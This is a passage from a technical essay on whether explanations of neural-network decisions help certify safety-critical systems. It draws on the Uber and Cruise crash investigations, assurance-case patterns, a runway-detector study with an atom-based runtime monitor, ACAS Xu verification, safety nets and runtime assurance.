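| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, alert sounds | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Starts to steer |

Even 1.2 seconds before impact, the car did not brake hard. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it programmed a one-second pause for the software to check the hazard or the driver to take over. No alert sounded when the pause began. By the time it ended, braking within the software's limits could not prevent the collision. In that case, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, but not to brake hard only to lessen the impact.

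An explanation could have helped only if the driver had been able to act on it in time. The car left a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it short of the pedestrian. At the end of that period, about two seconds before impact, a faithful display would have read something like "bicycle, moving along the next lane, not in our path". Every earlier reading also placed the object outside the car's path. A driver who trusted the display would have had less reason to brake than one who watched the road.

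The best warning in the data was the unstable classification. If a screen had shown this 3.8 seconds before impact, the driver would have had 1.8 seconds to read the message, look up, find the pedestrian and brake. Nineteen minutes earlier, a sound had warned the same driver that the system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. One response doesn't show how fast a driver can react, and people may react faster to a danger they can see. But reading a message takes the driver's eyes off the road, and at 44 miles per hour the car covered about 65 feet a second.

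Automatic braking works without anyone having to read an explanation. Volvo simulated how the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving, would have responded. The system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially. Uber had disabled the system because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Engineers solved both problems after the crash.

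### Why the driver was not watching

The driver's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, one glance lasted 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction then.

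The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. It treated her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system that rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, a condition that experiments with frequent errors do not reproduce.

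The driver's inattention was not unusual at Uber, which caught 18 other drivers using phones in less than a year even though it checked its cabin videos only occasionally. About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars. Redesigning the display would have done little to help a driver who was not looking at it.

The driver's training had explained the system's limitations and how to respond to jaywalking pedestrians, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge about the system as a factor. Uber later added a second person in the car and a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The revised software keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and it allows for pedestrians who cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, this software began braking more than four seconds before the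 original moment of impact.

A design explanation could have exposed the fault before anyone was hurt. A reviewer who read that the software discarded an object's history and assigned no goal to pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk could have compared this with how people cross city streets. But Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test, so no state reviewer had to examine the design.

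### A wrong inference in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, according to Smart Cities Dive. Fortune (2024) reports that it stopped, then pulled over with the woman underneath and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

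Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided. The robotaxi then misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact, so it moved to the edge of the road when it needed to make an emergency stop. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors behind this: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and had the car's own position wrong.

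The car had no driver on board to read an explanation. A message to a remote supervisor might have read "side impact, pulling over", which would have described the decision accurately and sounded sensible. To intervene, the supervisor would have needed a camera view of the woman and the power to stop the car before it had moved 20 feet.

The recorded data were far more useful afterwards, because engineers could follow the sequence second by second and find the faulty inference. But such data are useful only to people who see and understand them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise says one stated reason was that it had failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise had played, or tried to play, a video of the event to regulators. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully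 short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, transmission problems kept some of them from seeing the car pull over, and Cruise's staff did not mention it.

These findings come from a less independent source than the NTSB's. Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says the published report consists of a 109-page document by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on who knew and said what, and a redacted 86-page technical analysis. Cruise commissioned both, and Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM. The technical errors are probably reported fairly, because they embarrass Cruise. The law firm's statement that its evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators deserves more caution.

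### What investigators gain from records

EASA's idea of post-operation explainability covers accident investigation, where there is time to study a decision. Investigators can compare the software's record with other evidence. In Tempe, the dashboard video made the road look much darker than it was. It shows the pedestrian only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that no driver could have seen her in time. Four nights later, a police officer drove the same car slowly towards a colleague in similar dark clothes and saw the colleague from 637 feet away.

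Investigators can also change one thing and rerun the event in simulation, as Uber and Volvo did. This can show which design change would have changed the outcome, without relying on a heat map or a written explanation.

Both cars' records were easy to interpret because their software stored named intermediate results, such as "bicycle" or "side impact". A network that turns camera images directly into a path may store nothing comparable, so investigators would need a faithful explanation method to find out what went wrong. Alpamayo-R1 and similar driving models output written reasons, but experiments by Manalu and colleagues suggest that these have little influence on the path. If so, an investigator who relied on them could send engineers to repair the wrong part.

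### Mechanisms without frequencies

None of the pilots or drivers in these accidents had the kind of decision explanation that researchers propose. The reports show how much time people had and what the software had computed, which is enough to infer what such an explanation could have contained, but not whether it would have worked.

Accident investigations also leave out most successes. If a pilot breaks off an approach because a taxiway is highlighted, the aircraft lands ten minutes later and nobody opens an investigation. The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew recovered from the same fault in the same aircraft, but left the shaking control column and their use of the trim switches out of the log. Without the crash, safety researchers would probably never have learned of the recovery.

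Operators could collect some of this missing evidence. Uber asked drivers who took control to mark on a tablet whether the situation had been critical, and a complete record of such takeovers would include crashes that drivers prevented as well as those that happened. A developer could compare cars that display explanations with cars that don't, although, as with abandoned approaches, someone would have to reconstruct what would otherwise have happened.

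Even a few accidents can be strong evidence against a claim that people will almost always cope with a fault. Suppose an applicant had claimed that crews would lose the aircraft in only 1 of 100 encounters with the MCAS fault. If the three known flights were the only encounters and were independent, the chance of losing at least two aircraft would be about 3 in 10,000. The flights are not a random sample, because investigators learned about them through the crashes. But for two losses to be the expected number, about 200 crews would have had to encounter the fault, and nearly all of them would have had to land safely without anyone recognising what had happened.

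## Attempts to build certification evidence, with and without explanations

An accident investigation can reveal a false assumption in a safety argument, but an applicant for certification needs a sound argument before the system carries passengers. Some engineers look for evidence for that argument inside the neural network. Others leave the network unexplained and either prove mathematically what it can output or surround it with simpler equipment that limits the harm it can do.

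### From evidence to claim

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define the parts of an assurance case. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement about the system. *Evidence* is something that establishes facts, such as a test report, and an *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. The top claim for the landing system might be that it misleads the pilot on no more than 1 approach in 100,000. No single test could establish this, so the developer would divide it into smaller claims:

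1. The operational design domain covers the approaches the airline will fly.
2. Within that domain, the network marks the corners wrongly on no more than 1 approach in 1,000.
3. The runtime monitor catches at least 99 in 100 of these errors.
4. The flight computer runs the same network that the engineers tested.

If all four are true, the system misleads the pilot on at most 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 of approaches. A reviewer can challenge this multiplication separately from the test reports. As with a pilot's miss rate, the multiplication is valid only if the engineers measured the monitor's success on the network's own errors.

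None of the four claims mentions an explanation of a decision. An explanation could support the lower-level argument that good results at the tested airports will carry over to the others. That argument is stronger if the network uses the runway itself to find the corners rather than nearby hangars.

Lee and colleagues think AI makes a traditional assurance case harder to sustain, partly because developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and partly because a supplier may update the model without notice. Only the first problem applies to a landing network with frozen weights.

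*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) offers a reusable argument for the part of an assurance case that concerns explanations. Its top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context. To support this claim, the developer must show that the explanation method gives the kind of information people need and is faithful enough, and that the right people get the information at the right time and place, in a format they can understand. For an investigation of a bad landing, the right people would be engineers on the ground, and a table of numbers might suit them better than a highlight.

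Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of tissue types, and another recommends a diagnosis from the map. Doctors also work from scan to tissue to diagnosis, so they can follow the system's logic without an explanation of either network. Similarly, in the landing system, the pilot can look at the marked corners before the hand-written code uses them. In both systems, the person still has to notice when the intermediate result is wrong.

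A developer could satisfy every part of the pattern with a system that everyone understands but that often fails. Ward and Habli intend the pattern as part of a wider assurance case, which has to show how that understanding makes the system safer.

### What explanation methods can contribute

Ward and Habli see uses for explanation methods from preparing the data to investigating single decisions in service. Engineers can use the methods to find weaknesses in their data before those weaknesses affect a finished product. One method looks for the training examples that most influenced a model. If the runway detector misplaces corners in snow, this method might lead an engineer to a batch of snowy images on which someone had labelled the edge of the cleared strip instead of the edge of the runway. The engineer could then correct the labels and retrain the network, and new measurements of its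 errors would be the evidence that the correction worked.

Explanation methods can also help engineers check whether a finished model relies on sensible features. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, point out that nobody can write a complete specification for many medical decisions. Doctors can still check whether a model's predictions depend on valid clinical factors and agree with clinical knowledge. The researchers applied explanation methods to a model that predicts when patients can come off a ventilator, and used the results in a safety argument. They conclude that such methods are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety".

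According to Fresz and colleagues, ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether a model's decisions rest on relevant data, and road-vehicle developers can include this analysis in their pass/fail criteria. A criterion for the runway detector might require at least 80% of the highlighting to fall on the runway in 99% of test images. Failing would be a good reason to stop and look for the cause, but passing would be weaker evidence, because networks that behave differently in snow can have identical scores even when those scores are faithful.

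Investigators can use methods that are too slow to use in a cockpit. McDermid and colleagues report that DeepLIFT took one or two minutes on a modest computer to compare their two ventilator networks.

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts, who disagreed about how useful explanation methods are for certification. Some expected them to matter little, partly because authorities can set thresholds for performance. Others, especially those who had found real errors with these methods, wanted authorities to accept the results as one small piece of evidence among many. The researchers recruited all the experts through their own contacts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, so opinion elsewhere may differ.

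Two of the experts raised a more awkward problem, which is that few certifiers have the expertise to check the method that produces a heat map. Certifiers normally check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and assume that the evidence is correct. This is reasonable for a record of how far the marked corners were from the true ones. But a heat map is the output of another calculation, which can misrepresent the network even if the manufacturer is honest, so someone would have to check the explanation method as well as the explanation.

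### The proposal to certify by understanding

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue in *Explainable AI* that explainability could become a route to formal certification. They compare it to inspecting a structure instead of just recording that it has not collapsed. They argue that a model that relies on real physical mechanisms is more likely to work in new conditions than one that relies on coincidences in its training data. They want authorities to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding".

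Their proposed framework combines three methods, which engineers could apply to the runway detector as follows:

- *Compare explanations with known physics.* Perspective determines how fast the runway widens in the image as the aircraft approaches. If the network contains a feature that responds to the runway's width, engineers can check whether it grows at that rate.
- *Examine explanations during stress tests.* Engineers could gradually add haze to an image. If the highlights move from the runway to a line of trees while the corners are still accurate, the network may fail in slightly thicker haze.
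- *Treat inconsistent explanations as a sign of uncertainty.* If two almost identical frames produce very different highlights, the system could withhold its guidance.

The stress test is the most promising of these, because a test of accuracy alone reveals a problem only once the corners are wrong. But engineers would first have to count errors to establish that moving highlights usually precede them and that few occur without them. The inconsistent highlights are harder to interpret, since some explanation methods are unstable even when the network is stable. The comparison with physics works best where scientists have equations for the whole problem, as in fluid mechanics, the source of many of Vinuesa and colleagues' examples. Geometry determines a runway's shape in an image, but no equation describes all the ways tarmac can look in haze.

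The "trust by understanding" that Vinuesa and colleagues propose uses both performance tests and explanations. They warn that an explanation can create a false sense of understanding, so researchers must test explanations too. Their article sets out a programme and does not report a system that an authority has certified this way. If the programme succeeded, it could raise confidence before testing and so reduce the number of failure-free approaches needed.

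### Inside a runway detector

Valentin and colleagues carried out a small part of such a programme. They trained a *vision transformer* to find the four corners of a runway in an image. This type of network divides an image into patches and repeatedly combines information from them. They then examined what the network had learned.

The network divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide. It calculates 384 numbers for each patch, and a short final step turns these into corner positions. For each corner, the final step gives every patch a weight and takes the weighted average of the patch centres' positions. If one patch centred 105 pixels from the left edge has a weight of 0.75, and its neighbour centred at 119 pixels has 0.25, the corner lies at 0.75 × 105 + 0.25 × 119, or 108.5 pixels. The final step has only about 1,500 learned parameters, too few to work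 out much about runways by itself, so most of the network's information about runways must be in the 384 numbers for each patch.

A person cannot read those numbers one by one. Research on similar networks suggests that a concept corresponds to a pattern across all of them, and that the network adds several patterns together to represent a patch. The researchers therefore used a program to find 512 patterns, called *atoms*, that could approximately rebuild any patch:

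patch ≈ x₁ × atom 1 + x₂ × atom 2 + … + x₅₁₂ × atom 512

Here each x is the strength of an atom, and at most eight of them can be nonzero for any one patch. The sums reproduced over 90% of the variation in a held-out batch of patches. The analysis does not cover the remaining variation, which may also affect the corners.

Next, the researchers sorted the atoms into *content*, such as runway edges, and *style*, such as the colours of a particular simulator. Their images came from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite map services. They measured how often each atom was active in each source and divided the standard deviation of the four rates by their mean. An atom active on 2% of patches in every source scores 0, while one active on 8% in the flight simulator and on none elsewhere scores about 1.7. The researchers labelled the lower-scoring half of the atoms content and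 the other half style.

The pictures they published support this division. Some content atoms respond to runway markings, the edges of the tarmac or the horizon, while some style atoms respond to surface textures or rendering faults. But the pictures cover only eight atoms, from a selection that the researchers describe as slightly curated, and an authority would want to see many more. The method also measures consistency across the four sources rather than relevance, so if hangars stand beside runways in all four, an atom that responds to hangars counts as content. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give clear skies as an example of something all four sources might share.

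Finally, the researchers estimated how much the corner positions depend on each atom:

reliance = strength of the final step's response to the atom × average strength of the atom

Content atoms accounted for an encouraging 81.7% of the total. When the same network was trained without first learning from a large collection of general images, the share was 79.8%. Its median corner error on test images was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first network. The difference between the two shares could easily be due to chance, so this measure did not show which network was more accurate.

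Because the formula uses an average, it also gives little weight to rare events. With eight of 512 atoms active on each patch, an average atom is active on about one patch in 64. Suppose another atom affects the corners 100 times as strongly as the average atom but is active on only one patch in a million, when thin snow covers the markings. Its reliance score would be less than 1% of the average atom's, even if it ruined every approach in which it was active.

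Valentin and colleagues present reliance on content as a necessary condition for a sound network. Even this is open to question, since a network might recognise haze, which counts as style, and use it to correct for blurred edges. A better test, which they leave to future work, would remove each atom in turn and measure how far the corners move.

### A monitor that uses 34 atoms

The researchers also used the atoms to build a runtime monitor. It checks whether the network has recognised enough of a runway to justify using its output:

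score = σ(b + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂)

Each a is 1 if the atom is active in a summary of the image and 0 otherwise. The function σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers did not allow b to be positive or any weight β to be negative, so each active atom can only make acceptance more likely. For example, if b is −3 and three atoms each have a weight of 1.5, the score is 0.18 with one atom active and 0.82 with all three. Training reduced most of the weights to zero, leaving 34 atoms, of which 78% were content atoms.

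The monitor achieved an *AUROC* of 0.96, which means that it has a 96% chance of giving a higher score to a randomly chosen image it should accept than to a randomly chosen image it should reject. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor would score 1.

The difficulty of the task depended on the images. To make an acceptable image, the researchers' software cut random windows from a larger picture until one contained the whole runway with a margin around it. To make an unacceptable one, it cut a window from the same picture that contained none of the runway's four corners. Many such windows will show only sky, fields or buildings, so the monitor is good at recognising that a window contains no runway corners.

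In the landing examples, by contrast, a dangerous image of a taxiway in haze may activate many of the 34 atoms because it has edges, tarmac and a horizon. A correctly recognised runway will activate them even if the marked corners are three pixels out. Valentin and colleagues did not test the monitor on either kind of error. They also assumed that another program had already found the runway and cropped the image. At airports with parallel runways, which supplied 64% of the images, they painted a coloured square in one corner of each image to indicate which runway the network should mark. A real system could choose the wrong strip of tarmac before this network received the image.

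The result may also be slightly optimistic because the researchers used images from the test set to find the 512 atoms. The effect may be small, since the monitor's final weights came from separate examples and finding the atoms did not require knowing which windows lacked a runway. An applicant would still have to repeat the test with images that played no part in the design.

How many errors the monitor catches depends on the score at which it rejects an image, so the AUROC alone does not determine it. If the scores for good and bad images follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 can catch 90% of bad images while rejecting 12% of good ones. To catch 99%, it would have to reject 44% of good images. Pilots would soon stop using a system that withheld its guidance that often, unless it could combine many frames before deciding.

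To claim a failure rate, the developer would also need to measure how often the network makes dangerous errors on real approaches, how many of those errors the monitor catches, and how often the monitor rejects good guidance. The study used 47,472 test images, none taken by a camera on an aircraft. Even if every image had been an independent approach without an error, the 3/p rule would have supported a claimed failure rate no lower than about 6 in 100,000. But the median error was 1.9 pixels, close to the two-pixel level above which position errors can reach hundreds of metres.

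Valentin and colleagues claim less than this. They offer a way to inspect what a network represents and to report which expected features are missing when it rejects an image. That report is more specific than a general warning that an image is unusual, and an engineer could use it to find weaknesses.

### Proofs about collision avoidance

Engineers can sometimes make claims about every possible input without explaining any single decision. The best-known examples are small networks for ACAS Xu, the uncrewed-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. These networks are meant to reproduce a table of advice too large for current flight computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizontal table exceeds 2 gigabytes even after engineers reduced it by a factor of about 180. The latest versions of one common flight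 computer have 512 megabytes of memory.

These networks receive a few measurements, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, rather than an image, so engineers can write exact requirements for them. One example is "if the other aircraft is closer than this distance and straight ahead, never advise that the way is clear". In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that can check such requirements, and used it to examine ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks.

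A toy network shows how this works. Let r be the distance to the other aircraft on a scale from 0 to 1. The network warns the pilot if this danger score is above 0.5:

danger = 2 × max(0, 0.6 − r) − max(0, 0.3 − 2r)

Each "max" is a *rectified linear unit*, which outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. The requirement is that the network warns whenever r is 0.2 or less. At those distances the first unit is always on, while the second switches off at r = 0.15, so there are only two cases:

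- If r is below 0.15, danger = (1.2 − 2r) − (0.3 − 2r) = 0.9.
- If r is between 0.15 and 0.2, danger = 1.2 − 2r, which is never below 0.8.

The danger score is above 0.5 in both cases, so the requirement holds at every distance in the range, including untested ones. Reluplex instead searches for an input that breaks the requirement. If it rules out every case, it has proved the requirement.

A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex can rule out large groups of cases at once, but Christensen and colleagues note that the work can still grow exponentially with the size of the network. Other researchers have since developed methods that calculate the range of outputs a network can produce from a range of inputs. Julian and Kochenderfer used this approach in 2019 to study whole encounters, in which each piece of advice changes the aircraft's position and so affects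 the next. Studying whole encounters matters because advice can satisfy a requirement at each moment and still fail to keep two aircraft apart. In 2023 Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared several tools on collision-avoidance networks and found none that could both answer every question and handle large networks, according to Christensen and colleagues.

Another obstacle to proving the runway detector safe, besides size, is that nobody has a formula for exactly which pixel values show a runway. Even a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Engineers can specify a narrower property, for example that changing the brightness of any pixel in a particular image by up to 1% must not move the detector's estimate of a runway corner by more than one pixel. A proof of this would be useful evidence about small disturbances. It would not show that the detector had found the runway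 rather than a taxiway, or that it would still work when snow covers the markings, which changes the pixels by far more than 1%.

### Correcting a network with a table

For ACAS Xu, a *safety net* corrects the network using the original table, which provides an answer for every situation it lists. Engineers run the network on every situation in the table and store the correct advice wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system first checks the stored corrections for the current situation and uses the network only if it finds none.

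Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, openly available versions of ACAS X, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They trained and tested the networks on the same complete set of situations. This is acceptable here because each network only has to memorise a known table, but it would be a serious mistake in most machine learning.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
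|---|---|---|
| Situations in the table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored (approximate) | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of the safety net | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |
| Size of a plain list of correct advice, at one byte per situation | 2.1 MiB | 35 MiB |

The combined system gives the correct advice in every listed situation, however poor the network is, though a worse network needs a longer list of corrections. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of EASA's objectives for learning assurance without a statistical estimate of how the network will perform on new data.

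The bottom row, calculated from the number of situations, shows why the FAA asks about guaranteed backups. If a complete table of correct advice exists and fits in memory, the aircraft could use it directly. Christensen and colleagues compare their safety nets with a 4 GiB table, but that table belongs to the much larger ACAS Xu. They estimate that more efficient storage would shrink the larger safety net to about 20 MiB. Packing two pieces of advice into each byte would shrink the plain list to about 17 MiB. For these simplified systems, the network therefore seems to add complexity without saving memory. It could still be worthwhile for the full ACAS Xu, where each network would have to cover over a billion situations, but the researchers expect its safety net to be considerably larger too.

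The guarantee also applies only to the listed situations. Real encounters fall between them, so the system rounds each measurement to the nearest listed value. The turning system lists 41 directions over 360 degrees. If they are evenly spaced, rounding can shift the other aircraft's recorded position by up to 4.5 degrees, or nearly 1,600 feet at a range of 20,000 feet. An earlier safety net by Damour and colleagues in 2021 avoided this gap by dividing the possible situations into 304,000 boxes. A verification program tried to prove that the network's advice was acceptable throughout each box, and the system stored a correction wherever the proof failed. That work covered only one pair of aircraft speeds and the moment of closest approach.

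Agreement with the table does not prove that the table is right. The choices people made in building the table need their own design explanation and tests. The runway detector has no table. Engineers could store corrections for every training image, but the aircraft will never see exactly the same image again.

### Switching to a backup

*Runtime assurance* limits what the aircraft can do instead of trying to prove that the network is correct. F3269, a standard practice from the American standards organisation ASTM, describes the arrangement. A complex function controls the aircraft in normal conditions, although engineers cannot fully assure it. A simpler monitor checks whether the aircraft is approaching a safety limit, and if it is, a switch hands control to a simpler backup. The monitor, switch and backup need a higher level of assurance than the complex function.

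The FAA's question about the backup is easier to answer here than for the safety net, because a backup that only climbs away from the runway cannot replace the network. But the same question applies to the monitor, which needs to know where the aircraft is and might use GPS to find out. GPS can be accurate enough to check the network without being accurate enough to guide the landing. Suppose its error is up to 30 metres. The monitor could still easily tell that the aircraft was heading for a parallel taxiway 150 metres from the runway. But a runway 45 metres wide extends only 22.5 metres on either side of its centreline, so a pilot guided by the same GPS could land on the grass.

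This difference justifies using the network but also limits what the monitor can detect. If the monitor rejects only disagreements of more than 30 metres, it will accept a 25-metre error that puts the aircraft beside the runway. A monitor for gross errors can reduce what the developer has to prove about the network, but the developer still needs a failure rate showing that errors of this size are rare, or another check that can detect them.

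The monitor must also act early enough to leave the backup the height it needs, because an airliner keeps sinking for a moment after the pilot or autopilot commands a climb. Engineers can calculate this height from the aircraft's speed, engine response and weight, and confirm it in flight tests. They can also trace each line of a conventional monitor's code to a requirement. The developer can therefore explain the monitor's design without relying on an explanation of the network, which is a large advantage over a monitor built from the network's own atoms. A conventional monitor's sensors can still fail, and interference might disable GPS on the same foggy approach on which the network fails.

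### What test results cover

Engineers can test the network by comparing its output with the surveyed positions of the runway's corners, without an explanation or a formal definition of a runway. Alongside the usual development work, this may be enough for functions whose failure does less harm. Christensen and colleagues cite demonstrations that existing assurance processes can be applied, up to level C, to some machine-learning components, including one that recognises airport signs.

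A test result holds only for the operational design domain from which the images came. Ten thousand good approaches in summer are little evidence of how the system will perform in snow. One expert interviewed by Fresz and colleagues pointed out that ordinary software testing relies on the *uniformity hypothesis*, the assumption that one test can represent a group of similar inputs. A tester can reasonably assume that code which rejects a corner movement of 13 pixels will also reject one of 14. For an image network, nobody knows in advance which images belong in the same group, because two photographs of the same runway may look alike to a person and still produce very different errors.

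An explanation could help engineers choose better groups of test conditions. If it shows that the network relies heavily on painted markings, they should test worn, wet and snow-covered markings separately. To estimate the failure rate, they would then weight the errors measured in each group by how often airlines encounter those conditions.

Christensen and colleagues cite a review of research on certifying machine learning that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. A landing system would need a combination like this:

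| Claim needed | Evidence that could support it | Part an explanation plays |
|---|---|---|
| The operational design domain covers the approaches the airline will fly | Airport surveys, weather records and monitoring in service | May reveal a relevant condition that the developer forgot to list |
| The images represent that domain and have correct labels | Sampling records, independent checks of labels and images from aircraft cameras | Helps engineers find mislabelled examples and gaps |
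| Dangerous corner errors are rare enough | Errors counted on independent approaches that played no part in development | Suggests what to test and may raise confidence beforehand, but does not replace the count |
| The network relies on the runway and not its surroundings | Tests that cover the markings or remove nearby buildings from the images | Suggests which features to change |
| Small disturbances do not move the corners far | Formal proofs for selected images and tests on many others | None required |
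| The monitor catches enough of the network's errors | Trials on those errors, plus requirements and tests for the monitor itself | A design explanation is needed. A monitor that uses the network's atoms also needs evidence that they are reliable signs of error |
| The backup can take over safely | Performance calculations, simulation and flight tests | A design explanation of the backup is needed, but no explanation of the network's decisions |
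| Pilots catch the errors assigned to them | Experiments with airline crews using the actual display | Any explanation on the display is part of what the experiment tests |
| Investigators can find out why an approach went wrong | Recorded images, the exact software version and trial investigations | A faithful explanation can be central evidence |
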